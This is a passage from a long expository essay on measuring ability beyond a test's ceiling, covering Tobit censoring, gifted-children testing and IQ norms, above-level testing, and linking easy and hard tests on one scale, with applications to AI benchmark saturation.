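| | Normal tail | Exponential tail |
|---|---|---|
| Average of those at the ceiling | 1.40 | 1.56 |
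| Level that 1 in 100 exceed | 2.33 | 2.98 |
| Level that 1 in 1,000 exceed | 3.09 | 4.63 |
| Level that 1 in a million exceed | 4.75 | 9.56 |

The choice of tail hardly affects the class average, which is 0.03 with the exponential tail instead of 0. Ignoring the ceiling causes a much larger error, 0.11. The choice of tail matters more when more students are at the ceiling. If half of them are, the two tails give class averages 0.23 apart. For the most extreme students, the estimate depends more on the choice of tail than on anything in the data.

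In Hujar's review of earlier simulations, Tobit estimates also became biased when the errors weren't normal or their spread varied between students, and they got noticeably less accurate once 40% to 50% of the scores were at the ceiling.

### Evidence from school tests

Teachers in the United States worry about ceilings because some states judge them by value-added estimates, which measure how much a teacher's pupils improve compared with what their earlier scores predict. A pupil who gets the maximum score two years running shows no improvement, however much they learned.

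In *Value Added to What?*, Koedel and Betts (2010) simulated test ceilings of different severity to see how they affect value-added estimates. The estimates barely changed over a wide range of ceilings, but they changed substantially when the ceiling was as low as in minimum-competency tests, which many pupils find easy. Koedel and Betts also tried a Tobit model, which Hujar reports improved the estimates considerably, especially in the minimum-competency case.

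This is reassuring for most teachers but less so for those who teach mainly gifted pupils. Hujar reports that Koedel and Betts found that ceilings lowered the estimates for teachers of high-ability students, and that Resch and Isenberg (2018) found the same in *How do Test Scores at the Ceiling Affect Value-Added Estimates?* This is compatible with the finding for most teachers, since a ceiling that affects 5% of pupils overall can affect most of a gifted class.

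*Modeling Outcomes With Floor or Ceiling Effects* (McBee, 2010) introduced the Tobit model to researchers in gifted education. McBee simulated a dataset, imposed a ceiling on it and showed that the Tobit model recovered the original estimates, while ordinary regression gave biased ones. Simulations like this are a good check that the method works when its assumptions hold, but they can't show whether real students' scores meet those assumptions.

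Hujar's own study is a harder test because she used real scores and could compare the corrected estimates with something close to the truth. The data came from MAP Growth, an adaptive test that gives able students questions from above their grade. More than 300,000 American students in each of four groups took it up to nine times over three years. Hujar first estimated their monthly growth from the full scores. She then capped the scores at levels matching the top of North Carolina's grade-level tests and checked how much of the growth lost to the cap a Tobit model could recover.

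Across all students, the cap made almost no difference because fewer than 1% of scores reached it. The table gives the results for the strongest students. Ten points on the MAP Growth scale equal one logit.

| Students | Growth lost to the cap, points per month | Growth recovered | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5%, elementary mathematics | 0.07 | 0.03 | 43% |
| Top 5%, elementary reading | 0.08 | 0.05 | 63% |
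| Top 5%, middle school mathematics | 0.28 | 0.06 | 21% |
| Top 5%, middle school reading | 0.06 | 0.02 | 33% |
| Top 2%, elementary mathematics | 0.08 | 0.05 | 63% |
| Top 2%, elementary reading | 0.18 | 0.04 | 22% |
| Top 2%, middle school mathematics | 0.36 | 0.05 | 14% |
| Top 2%, middle school reading | 0.16 | about 0.01 | 12% |

The Tobit model always moved the estimate in the right direction, but it recovered least where the cap had distorted the estimate most. In middle school mathematics, the cap lowered the estimate for the top 2% by 0.36 points a month, or about a third of a logit over a ten-month school year, and the model recovered only a seventh of that.

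The Tobit model probably performs better in general than these figures suggest. The cap rose from grade to grade, but Hujar's model allowed only one limit, which she set at the highest, so scores capped at a lower grade's limit were treated as uncapped. Hujar acknowledges the problem and recommends developing software that can handle several limits. The scores of a group selected as the top 5% or 2% also may not follow a normal curve, although Hujar inspected the plots and thought they did.

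Hujar also applied the model to older results from the North Carolina tests, for which the true growth is unknown. On MAP Growth, the strongest students had improved faster in mathematics than the rest, by 0.27 points a month in elementary school and 0.19 in middle school. On the state tests, students the state had labeled gifted improved slightly more slowly than the others in mathematics and much more slowly in reading. The Tobit correction reversed this only in elementary mathematics, and only after she lowered the assumed ceiling to the 95th percentile. The two datasets cover different students, years and definitions of ability, so the ceiling may not explain all of the difference. But even after the correction, a researcher with only the state tests might well have concluded that gifted children learn less.

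### Norms beyond the sample

Scoring tables for intelligence tests rely on a similar assumption when they extend to scores beyond those of anyone in the sample. The oldest method of scoring children divided a child's mental age, the age at which the average child does equally well, by their actual age and multiplied by 100, so it didn't need to assume a distribution. Hollingworth's Child E, with an IQ of 187, had a mental age of about fifteen and a half at eight.

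This ratio IQ expresses how far ahead a child is in years of development. It makes little sense for adults, because average performance stops rising with age. Even among children, a year of development at five is probably a bigger step than a year at fifteen. Modern tests use a deviation IQ instead. They convert a child's rank among children of the same age to a position on the normal curve, then report 100 plus 15 points for every standard deviation above the mean. The older Stanford-Binet used 16 points.

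Ratio IQ and deviation IQ diverge at high scores. In *High Range Tests*, the Mega Society, which is for people who score at the one-in-a-million level, gives the example of a ten-year-old who does as well as an average twenty-year-old and so has a ratio IQ of 200. A deviation IQ of 200, with 16 points per standard deviation, would occur about once in five billion people. On that scale, Child E's 187 would occur about once in 37 million, so Hollingworth would have been very lucky to come across such a child.

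The extended norms for the Wechsler children's scale use deviation scores. Raiford and colleagues derived them by the same procedures as the original norms and kept them consistent with the normal curve. The main sample had 2,200 children aged 6 to 16, or about 200 for each year of age. The best of 200 children would be expected to have an IQ of about 139. The new maximum subtest score, 28, is six standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to one child in a billion. The new maximum composite score, 210, corresponds to one in nine trillion, many times the number of people who have ever lived.

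To support the new norms, Raiford and colleagues reported that experts on giftedness found the scores of the 108 gifted children to be as expected. This is rather weak evidence, and the scores themselves give some reason for doubt. A subtest score of 26 should occur once in about 20 million children, so about two of the roughly 45 million children of these ages in the United States should reach it on any given subtest. Yet the gifted sample included one 26 on each of three subtests: Similarities, Matrix Reasoning and Digit Span. Such scores are probably much more common than the normal curve implies, although psychologists who specialize in gifted children do see unusual cases.

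The previous edition had even less data at the top. In a forum thread started by bronxmom (2009), a user quoted the publisher's report that none of the 2,200 children in the sample had reached a full-scale IQ of 150. That edition's extended norms also went up to 210. Another parent wrote that the extended norms turned a very small gap between two of her children into a fairly large one. Bronxmom asked whether the large gap showed in real life, which is worth asking about any extrapolated norm.

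### The Mega Test

Amateur test designers wrote tests for people above the ceiling of ordinary IQ tests. The best known is Ronald Hoeflin's Mega Test, which the American magazine Omni published in April 1985. It has 48 difficult questions, half of them verbal analogies and the rest spatial or numerical problems. Readers had no time limit and could use reference books and pocket calculators. About 3,200 of them mailed in their answers, and the median score was 15.

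The questions were hard enough to distinguish between very able people, since nobody in this group got more than 45 right. The difficulty was deciding what IQ each score represented. Hoeflin asked readers to report their earlier results on other tests and matched the two sets of scores. In *Excerpt from a Letter from Ron Hoeflin on Mega Test Renorming* (1998), he explained that one version of his norms used 222 reported SAT scores and covered raw scores from 4 to 39, or IQs from 120 to 168. Above 39 he had to extrapolate, and "opinions vary on how that should be done." Extrapolating along a straight line instead of a curve would move the one-in-a-million level from 43 correct answers to 46. In *Excerpt from a Letter from Ronald K. Hoeflin*, he defended the curve at the top partly on the grounds that it mirrored the one at the bottom, where he had some data.

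Norms from different people also gave different IQs for the same score. Darryl Miyaguchi's *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests* quotes an original estimate of 176 for 42 correct answers, or about one person in a million if the standard deviation is 16 points. *Do the Mega and Titan Tests Yield Accurate Results?* (Redvaldsen, 2020) gives 163 for the same score, or about one in 24,000. Redvaldsen found Hoeflin's most recent norms too high by 5 points at a raw score of 20 and by 11 at a raw score of 40.

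The psychologist Roger Carlson criticized the Mega Test in 1991, Redvaldsen recounts, because nobody supervised the test-takers or checked the earlier scores they reported. Access to a good library could also raise a person's score. Redvaldsen adds that the test correlated only 0.37 with the Stanford-Binet and 0.14 with the Wechsler adult scale. These correlations are low partly because almost everyone in the sample was well above average and some of the earlier scores probably dated from childhood, but they are still a poor basis for matching scores. Another attempt at norming, in the Mega Society's *Reply to Rick Rosner on Comparative Statistics*, used 98 pairs of scores with a correlation of 0.36. With a correlation that low, someone three standard deviations above the mean on the Mega Test would be expected to be only about one above the mean on the other tests, but matching the scores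 by rank treats that person as three above on both.

Redvaldsen's own method has a different problem. From 121 reported scores on three other tests, he estimated that the average reader had an IQ of 137. He then assumed that the 1,566 readers who scored 15 or more were distributed like the part of the general population above 137, which is about the top 1%. The best of 1,566 such people is about one in 150,000 of the population, or an IQ of 170, which is what he gave the reader with 45 correct answers. But the method would have given the top scorer an IQ of about 170 even if the test had been much easier or harder. Redvaldsen concludes that the Mega Test probably reaches the one-in-a-million level somewhere between 46 and 48 correct answers, though he has no data on anyone who scored that high.

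### Rarity and amount

A deviation IQ shows how rare a score is, but we often want to know how much more able one person is than another. Rarity doesn't show that, just as coming first out of a thousand runners doesn't show whether the winner led by a step or by a minute.

Suppose A and B from the earlier example have abilities of 6 and 8 logits, in a population whose abilities follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 logits. About one member in 740 is then at least as able as A, and about one in 32,000 is at least as able as B. If the standard deviation is 3 logits, those figures become one in 44 and one in 260. The wider spread changes how rare A and B are but not the distance between them in logits, so B's odds of success on any item are still 7.4 times A's.

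Estimating how much ability someone has from how rare it is requires knowing the shape of the distribution, which the test can't measure above its ceiling. In the earlier example, the one-in-a-million person was 4.75 standard deviations above the mean with a normal tail and 9.56 with an exponential one. In either case, that person would have an IQ of 171 on the Wechsler scale, because the scale converts ranks into points as if the tail were normal. A gap of 30 IQ points at the top therefore doesn't necessarily mean the same difference in problem-solving as 30 points in the middle.

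### AI models as a population

All of these corrections require test-takers to come from a population, and AI models don't really have one. Developers decide which models to build, and researchers decide which of them to test. Hujar could at least compare students with others in the same grade, but a new AI model has no equivalent group.

If a researcher gave AI models deviation IQs, the best of the 12 models in Zhou and colleagues' audit would be in the top twelfth, which gives an IQ of 121. The best of the 114 in Land and Bikel's would get 136. The same model could get either score depending on which models it was compared with, and a researcher could raise its score further by adding a hundred weak models.

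Many models also share training data or descend from the same base model, so a dozen models may provide much less independent evidence than a dozen students. Small sets of models cause problems in simulations too. There is little reason to trust a normal curve fitted to a few related models, especially in the tail.

The most serious problem is that the leading models often all reach the ceiling, as on MATH-500. If an analyst treats every score as censored, each one contributes only the probability of being above the ceiling. The product of these probabilities keeps rising with the assumed average ability, so the estimate is infinite, as it is for one perfect score. The Tobit model needs a good number of scores below the ceiling, and a benchmark's older models can supply them only if something connects the old models to the new.

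Release date or the computing power used in training can provide that connection. An analyst who regresses ability on release date doesn't have to treat the models as a random sample from a population, but does have to assume that ability follows a trend over time and that individual models scatter around it in a regular way.

Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, with abilities of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 logits, and the benchmark can't measure anything above 3. The recorded abilities are 0, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3. An ordinary regression on these estimates a gain of 0.63 logits per release instead of 1. A censored regression treats the last three as "3 or more", so a steady gain of one logit per release fits all six exactly.

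Leaving out the last three models would give the same answer in this tidy example. With real data, leaving out models at the ceiling tends to make progress look too slow, because the models that remain near the ceiling are disproportionately those that did worse than the trend. The censored regression avoids this bias and gets some information from a model reaching the ceiling. If the trend predicts 3.4 logits for a model and the scatter around it has a standard deviation of 0.5, reaching the ceiling raises the estimate of the model's ability to 3.58. If the trend predicts 5, the estimate stays at 5.00, because the model was almost certain to reach the ceiling.

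An analyst can therefore use the method to estimate the rate of progress during a period when most models were still below the ceiling, or to avoid underrating a model that has just reached it. For models well above the ceiling, the estimate only extends the trend. If the last three models in the example had abilities of 3, 6 and 9 logits because progress had sped up, the benchmark would have recorded the same six numbers, and the regression would still have put the newest model at 5.

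## Using tests made for more advanced test-takers

A tester can give a harder test instead of assuming how ability is distributed above the first test's ceiling. The tester rarely has to write a new test for a gifted child, because schools and colleges already have tests for older students. Educators call this practice out-of-level or above-level testing.

### From Child E to the talent searches

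Hollingworth tried this with Child E, the eight-year-old for whom the Stanford-Binet scale didn't go high enough. Hansen recounts that she then gave him adult tests, including a Columbia University admission test and the Army Alpha, which the American army used on recruits.

The practice became common only half a century later, through Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University. *Intellectual Talent* (Benbow and Lubinski, 1996) includes his account of how it began. A computer science instructor told him about Joseph Bates, an eighth grader in a summer program at the university. In January 1969 Stanley gave Bates, then 13, the SAT and several other college entrance tests, because he thought a boy who could handle college courses could also handle college tests. Bates scored surprisingly high. The high schools Stanley approached thought it ridiculous to let Bates take their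 advanced courses, so Bates enrolled at Johns Hopkins instead and had a master's degree by 17.

After a second 13-year-old did equally well, Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in September 1971. In March 1972 it gave the mathematics section of the SAT to seventh and eighth graders from the top 5% in the Baltimore area. Stanley reports that there were 450 of them, though another chapter of the book gives 396.

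The university talent searches that grew out of this still work in two stages. Children who score near the ceiling of their school's ordinary test go on to take a college entrance test, which spreads out their scores. By the mid-1990s, 150,000 to 200,000 children were taking part each year. Lupkowski-Shoplik, Hinshaw and colleagues (2025) argue in *Above-Level Testing in K-12 Schools* that ordinary schools should now use the same method to set work for able pupils all year round.

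Stanley's group called children mathematically precocious if they scored at least 500 out of 800 before turning 13, which at least the top 1% of the age group could do. About one child in 10,000 scored 700. Because so many children took the test, a figure like that can be estimated largely by counting high scorers, whereas the extended Wechsler norms had to be extrapolated.

### What a harder test gains

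Hujar reports that the psychologist Russell Warne reviewed the literature on above-level testing in 2012 and found five arguments for the practice: it raises the ceiling, spreads the scores out, makes them more reliable, allows sounder interpretations and reduces regression to the mean. Hujar adds that the supporting evidence varied in strength.

Harder items raise a test's ceiling. Suppose 6 logits are added to the difficulty of every item on the fifty-item test, whose difficulties originally ranged from −2 to 2. A and B, with abilities of 6 and 8 logits, would then perform as people with abilities of 0 and 2 would on the original test. Their expected scores would fall from 49.7 and 50.0 to 25.0 and 40.5, and the standard errors of their ability estimates would fall from 1.89 and 5.08 logits to 0.34 and 0.40.

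The new test has a ceiling too, six logits higher, and some children reach it. In Benbow and Lubinski's book, the mathematician Arnold Ross describes a boy who scored 800, the maximum, on the SAT's mathematics section at 12. Hansen mentions an Australian, Adrian Seng, who scored 760 at eight.

A harder test can also become too easy as a child grows up. *Examining Predictors of Academic Growth in Secondary School Among Academically-Advanced Youth* (Allen and Wai, 2018) followed 460,033 students who took the ACT, another college entrance test, in seventh grade and again about four and a half years later. Their average score rose from 17.7 to 26.7 on the test's scale of 1 to 36. A student who went from 13 to 16 gained 5.7 points less than expected for that starting score. The same 3-point gain from 32 to 35 was about as much as expected, because so little of the scale remained above 32.

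A test can be too hard as well as too easy, and guessing makes this worse. If weak test-takers get a share c of the items right by guessing, the information from an item with a discrimination of 1 is:

I = [(P − c)/(1 − c)]² × (1 − P)/P

With five options and pure guessing, c is 0.2. An item two logits too easy for a child then gives information of 0.082, while one two logits too hard gives 0.034. A tester who isn't sure how advanced a test to use therefore loses less information by choosing one that is slightly too easy. Hansen's rule is to keep moving to harder tests until the child's score falls within two standard deviations of the test's average.

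Hansen's figures for students in the 99th percentile on tests for their own grade come from a 1986 article by Joyce VanTassel-Baska. In full, they show how widely the SAT spreads such students out:

| SAT score | Mathematics | Verbal |
|---|---|---|
| 200–300 | 2% | 6% |
| 310–400 | 21% | 39% |
| 410–500 | 40% | 40% |
| 510–600 | 29% | 13% |
| 610–700 | 6% | 2% |
| 710–800 | 1% | 1% |

The grade-level test had not distinguished between these students. A range of scores on the more advanced test is weak evidence that they differ in ability, since scores would also vary if everybody guessed. The evidence is stronger if the same students come out ahead when they are tested again.

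Differences in seventh graders' ACT scores mostly reflect real differences between the students. In Allen and Wai's sample, seventh-grade scores correlated 0.737 with scores at the end of high school. Random error in either test lowers this correlation, so if the errors in the two tests were unrelated, at least 0.737², or 54%, of the variance in the seventh-grade scores reflected real differences. The true share is probably much higher, because students also change in four and a half years, which lowers the correlation further. The ACT's published reliability of 0.96 for the overall score also suggests a higher share, since these seventh graders varied only slightly less than the college-bound students who normally take the test.

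*Differentiating Among High-Achieving Learners* (LeBeau, Assouline and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of scoring the above-level tests of 1,893 high-achieving pupils in grades four to six. Classical scoring counts correct answers, while IRT scoring can also take account of which items a pupil got right, so it can separate pupils with the same total.

Suppose ten items all have difficulty 0, but five have a discrimination of 1.5 and five of 0.5. Two pupils each get seven right. One gets all five high-discrimination items and two of the others, so her maximum-likelihood ability estimate is 1.51 logits. The other gets two high-discrimination items and all five low-discrimination items, so his estimate is 0.16. LeBeau and colleagues point out that such differences could change which pupils a school considers ready for advanced courses.

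The two pupils should get different estimates only if the item discriminations are right for ten-year-olds as well as for the older students the test was written for. In the one-parameter model, all items discriminate equally, so the two pupils would get the same estimate.

The argument about regression to the mean is harder to settle. People chosen for very high scores tend to score lower the next time, because some of them were lucky. A test that measures them more reliably should show less of this. In Allen and Wai's sample, students two standard deviations above the group's average in seventh grade would be expected to end up about 1.5 above it, so there was still plenty of regression. Some of that was luck and some was real change, but two scores per student aren't enough to work out how much was due to each.

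The children's later achievements are better evidence that the scores mean something. In a chapter of Benbow and Lubinski's book, Camilla Benbow and Leroy Wolins summarize a study in which Benbow followed students in the top 1% of mathematical ability from age 13 to 23. She compared the top quarter of this group, by SAT score, with the bottom quarter. On continuous measures of academic achievement, mostly in mathematics and science, the top quarter was ahead by an average of 0.80 standard deviations. On categorical measures, the average difference was 0.46. If achievement follows a normal curve in both groups, a gap of 0.80 means the average student in the top quarter did better than about 79% of the bottom quarter.

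That is a large difference between children whom a grade-level test would have put in the same percentile. But teaching may explain some of it, because Stanley's group also used SAT scores to decide which children to offer special classes.

Duke University Talent Identification Program's *Gifted Education*, a fact sheet for parents from one of the talent searches, states that "no matter how high you go, higher scores are linked to higher outcomes". Benbow's comparison doesn't establish this for the very highest scorers. Its top group, the top quarter of the top 1%, starts at about one child in 400, and differences among the top one in 10,000 might matter less or more.

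Like MAP Growth, above-level tests change estimates of how fast gifted children learn. Hujar reports that when Warne measured growth with an above-level test in 2014, gifted students gained more than typical students in the norm group.

### Schooling and speed

A test for 17-year-olds may measure something different in a 12-year-old. The SAT's mathematics questions assumed a year of algebra and some geometry, and most of the seventh graders who took it hadn't studied algebra. Time was also short. The January 1981 version had two half-hour sections, one with 25 questions (72 seconds each) and one with 35 (51 seconds each). A low score could mean that a child reasons poorly, hasn't covered the material or works slowly.

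Benbow and Wolins examined each item in that version except one faulty question. They compared 8,879 gifted seventh graders with 7,351 high school students, most of them bound for college. On a typical item, about 51% of the high school boys and 42% of the high school girls answered correctly, compared with 40% of the seventh-grade boys and 33% of the seventh-grade girls. To compare items fairly, they converted each percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% became 0 and 90% became 1.28. The item difficulties for the two age groups correlated at 0.95, and Benbow and Wolins concluded that the test measured both groups with comparable precision.

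I would expect most readers to find a correlation of 0.95 reassuring.

The similar order of item difficulty in the two groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because the items ranged so widely in difficulty that almost any two groups would have found a similar order. The variance components in the same chapter are more informative: 0.0279 for age and 0.0248 for the interaction between age and item. The average item was about 0.24 units harder for the seventh graders, but that gap had a standard deviation of about 0.22 across items, so some items were much harder for the younger group while others were no harder.

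Nine of the 59 items were easier for the seventh graders than for the high school students. Benbow and Wolins thought these items all required abstract reasoning more than advanced mathematical knowledge. A test with only such items would have put the seventh graders ahead, and a test without them would have put the seventh graders further behind. The measured gap between a child and a 17-year-old therefore depends on the mix of items. The interaction between sex and item was less than a fifth as large as the interaction between group and item.

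In *Above-Level Test Item Functioning Across Examinee Age Groups*, Warne, Doty and colleagues (2016) ran two studies of how test items work for younger and older students. In the first, item difficulties on the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills for gifted middle school students correlated highly with those for older students. The second compared middle school and high school students with similar intelligence test scores. The high school students finished SAT mathematics items faster and were more familiar with the content. Warne and colleagues concluded that most items work much the same way for both groups, but that the local curriculum or a child's own education can change how some of them work.

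The objection is partly right, but when a child hasn't been taught the material, the score is more likely to understate the child's reasoning than to exaggerate it. For example, a 12-year-old who scores 600 without having studied algebra probably reasons better than a 17-year-old who scores 600 after years of it. Comparing two children is riskier, because one may have been taught more of the material. Allen and Wai found that students who took advanced courses between their two ACT tests improved more than those who didn't. Abler students may choose such courses, but the ACT is meant to measure what students learn at school, so we should expect teaching to have some effect.

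Benbow and Stanley suggested that children who haven't learned the standard methods have to work the answers out, so the SAT would test reasoning more directly at 12 than at 17. Lola Minor and Benbow looked for such a difference by comparing which items clustered together at each age. According to the editors' summary, both age groups responded to the test similarly. That supports using the test with children, but it gives little support to Benbow and Stanley's suggestion.

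For AI models, the bias is probably in the opposite direction. A language model has read far more than any student, so it may easily answer questions that are hard for people because few know the material. A model with the same score as a human expert may therefore be weaker than the expert at reasoning.

### Harder benchmarks for AI models

AI developers also move to a harder test when one is saturated, such as from GSM8K to MATH-500. Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many disciplines, was meant to be about as hard as a written exam with known answers can be.

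When Phan and colleagues introduced the test in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), the best model scored 8%. Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). If we treat all the questions as equally difficult, with a discrimination of 1, this is a rise of 3.5 logits in 22 months, or a 33-fold increase in the odds of a correct answer.

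Not all of this improvement comes from the models' own ability. The models in the original paper had no tools, and the exam is easier for a model that can look things up or run calculations. Phan and colleagues also rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer. Some questions passed this filter only because those models happened to get them wrong, so the first scores made the questions look harder than they were. This is another case of regression to the mean, which would have raised later scores a little even if the models hadn't improved.

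The exam now measures the best models better than it did when it was new. At a success rate of 8%, the information from an item is 0.08 × 0.92, or about 0.07. At 74.2%, it is 0.19. In early 2025, nearly all the questions were too hard to reveal much about the models, as the SAT's would be for a child who isn't ready for it. The exam will become uninformative again as scores approach the highest score its answer key allows.

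The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. With 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error is about three points each way, so HLE-Diamond can still separate models near this level that differ by more than a few points. The 68% doesn't show whether the refined version is harder, because the 74.2% on the original came from a different model.

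When a 12-year-old scores 500 on the SAT, the tester can compare that score with those of the many older students who took the same test. Neither version of Humanity's Last Exam has an equivalent group of people, because no one knows enough subjects to sit the whole exam as an expert. A score of 74.2% therefore can't be interpreted in the same way. The exam can still rank AI models, which is what developers mostly use it for.

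### Problems that nobody has solved

Human experts can calibrate a question only if some of them can answer it. If every expert in a group has an ability of 5 logits, the one-parameter model gives a problem that half of them solve a difficulty of 5 logits. A problem that a tenth of them solve has a difficulty of 5 + ln 9, or about 7.2. If none of them solve it, the difficulty estimate is infinite, for the same reason that a perfect score gives an infinite ability estimate.

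A problem that nobody has solved can still serve as a test item if people can check a solution. Mathematics has many such problems. In 2026 the AI model Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Long proofs take more work to check, but a computer can do much of it. OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems, with a version for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Lean checks that every step follows, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses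 the intended claim.

How much does one such success show? Suppose n experts of equal ability have each tried a problem and failed, and an AI model then solves it. Let r be the ratio of the model's odds of success to an expert's. Given that exactly one of the n + 1 succeeded, the one-parameter model gives the probability that it was the AI model:

r / (r + n)

The probability does not depend on the problem's difficulty, which is unknown. With 25 experts and a model no better than they are, r is 1 and the probability is 1 in 26. The probability reaches 5% when r = n/19, so n/19 is a 95% lower bound on r. For 25 experts the bound is 1.3, or only 0.27 logits above the experts. For 1,000 experts it is 53, or 3.96 logits. Neither case gives an upper bound, and neither does a perfect score.

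A thousand mathematicians failing to solve a famous problem is much stronger evidence of its difficulty than five failing to solve an obscure one. But mathematicians learn the same methods and read about each other's failures, so the thousand attempts aren't independent and might provide only as much evidence as a few dozen independent ones. It is also unclear what counts as one attempt, since a person may spend years on a problem and a developer can run a model thousands of times in parallel.

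If a developer tries a model on a hundred open problems and announces only the one it solved, the calculation above is much too favorable to the model, because a model no better than the experts might well have solved one or two of the hundred. To account for the failures, a tester would need the full list of problems, chosen before the model started.

An open problem is also hard to use twice. The SAT's developers could try a question on thousands of students, but once a proof is public, later models may have read it in training. Testers can get around this by giving the problem to models trained before the proof appeared. If some solve it and others fail, testers can place its difficulty on the same scale as the models' abilities.

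Newer models can calibrate questions that every older model failed, much as older students calibrated the SAT for Stanley's seventh graders. This helps in judging last year's models, but no stronger test-taker exists to calibrate questions for the strongest current model. If that model solves an open problem, its solution shows that it is ahead of those who tried and failed, but not by how much.

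## Putting easy and hard tests on one scale

A harder test can distinguish between two test-takers who both reached the ceiling of an easier one, but its scores don't show how far either of them is above the others who took the easier test. To find that out, the tester has to link the two tests, which means putting their scores on one scale using anchors, the items or test-takers that both tests share.

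### How schools link grades

A third-grade mathematics test and a fifth-grade one contain different questions, so a score of 10 out of 20 means something different on each. Schools that want to follow a child's progress use a vertical scale, a single scale spanning several grades. Test developers usually build one by putting some of the same questions on the tests for neighboring grades. If fourth graders do better than third graders on the shared questions, the difference must come from the pupils. The other option is to give both tests to the same pupils, so that any difference in their results must come from the tests.

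Briggs demonstrates the method in *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt* with simulated pupils, whose true abilities are known. Grades 3 to 6 each have 1,000 pupils and a 20-item test, and tests for neighboring grades share ten items. From grade 3 to grade 6, the true average abilities are 0, 0.8, 1.4 and 1.8 logits.

In separate calibration, the analyst fits the one-parameter model to each grade on its own. The software sets every grade's average ability to zero, so a shared item looks harder in grade 3 than in grade 4. The linking constant is the average difference in difficulty across the ten shared items. It was 0.82 logits between grades 3 and 4, 0.57 between grades 4 and 5, and 0.40 between grades 5 and 6. Adding the three constants puts grade 6's average ability at 1.78 logits on the grade 3 scale.

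In joint calibration, the analyst fits all four grades at once and allows each shared item only one difficulty. Here the two methods gave nearly the same averages:

| Grade | True average | Separate calibration, then chain | Joint calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1.40 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 6 | 1.80 | 1.78 | 1.78 |

Joint calibration doesn't need a chain of links between grades, but it assumes that one model with a single ability fits every grade. Separate calibration makes it easier to notice when a shared item's difficulty changes oddly from one grade to the next.

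In 1925, Louis Thurstone linked grades by converting the proportion of pupils who got a shared item right into a position on the normal curve. When Briggs tried this on simulated third and fourth graders, the gap between the grades came out at 0.34, compared with 0.8 in logits. The figure is smaller because the method's units are larger than logits and because averaging over pupils of very different abilities makes the gap look smaller.

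### How errors build up

Every link has some error, and the top grade is usually at the far end of the chain. If each link has a standard error of 0.1 logits and the errors are independent, the standard error across nine links is 0.1 × √9 = 0.3 logits. If every link is off by 0.1 logits in the same direction, the total error is 0.9 logits.

Testing companies have a similar problem with equating, which links each new version of an exam to earlier versions. Guo notes in *Accumulative Equating Error after a Chain of Linear Equatings* that after many such steps, the accumulated error may no longer be negligible next to the standard error of measurement. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2011) studied the problem in *Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift*, using SAT data from 44 administrations. Linking each new version to several old ones instead of one can slow scale drift.

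More links don't help if they are all biased the same way. Suppose three of the ten items shared by grades 3 and 4 are a logit easier for fourth graders than their ability predicts, because their teachers have just covered the topic. The linking constant will then be 0.3 logits too large. Psychometricians use the term differential item functioning when an item is easier or harder for one group than for another of equal ability. *Vertical Scaling with Moderated Nonlinear Factor Analysis* points out that the common designs rely on the shared items being free of it, or on its effects in opposite directions cancelling out.

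Real tests don't always meet this condition. In *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling*, Student, Briggs and Davis (2025) linked grades 3 to 7 of a widely used American mathematics test in three ways. Growth from grade to grade looked much larger when the shared items came from the upper grade of each pair than when they came from the lower grade, and a mixture gave results in between. The upper-grade items also seemed less comparable across grades, likely because the older pupils had been taught the material in them and the younger ones mostly hadn't. The measured gap in logits between a gifted fourth grader and the average seventh grader may therefore depend on which items the test's developers chose to share between grades.

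### A link between three tests

Suppose an easy, a medium and a hard test each have 100 items, and all the items on a test are equally difficult. A and B, with abilities of 6 and 8 logits, get full marks on the easy test. Two weaker test-takers, C and D, provide the links:

| Test-taker | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 88% | 27% | not taken |
| D | not taken | 73% | 12% |
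| A | 100% | not taken | 50% |
| B | 100% | not taken | 88% |

We can set the easy test's difficulty to 0. C's score of 88% then gives C an ability of ln(0.88/0.12), or 1.99 logits. C scores 27% on the medium test, and ln(0.27/0.73) is −0.99, so that test's difficulty is 0.99 above C's ability, at about 2.99. D scores 73% on the medium test, so D's ability is 0.99 above its difficulty, at 3.98. D scores 12% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 1.99 above D's ability, at 5.97. A gets half of the hard items right, so A's ability is also 5.97, and B's is 7.97.

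These are almost exactly the true values, although the easy test alone gave A and B the same infinite estimate. The small differences come from rounding the percentages.

With 100 items per test, chance variation in C's answers gives the first link a standard error of 0.38 logits, and chance variation in D's answers does the same for the second. Together, the two links have a standard error of 0.54, and chance variation in B's own answers on the hard test raises the standard error of B's position to 0.62. The gap between A and B has a standard error of only 0.37, because both took the hard test and an error in the links moves them up or down by the same amount. The links are needed to compare B with C, but not to compare B with A.

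With twenty linking test-takers like C and twenty like D, the standard error of the two links would fall from 0.54 to 0.12. But each of them would have to get some items right and some wrong on both tests they take. If C had scored 100% on the easy test, the estimates of C's ability and the medium test's difficulty would both have been infinite.

AI models are convenient for linking tests because the same model can take any number of them without getting tired or remembering the questions. But developers often stop running old benchmarks on new models, so the links tend to depend on older models.

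### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI uses shared test-takers to put AI benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original method, which has this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

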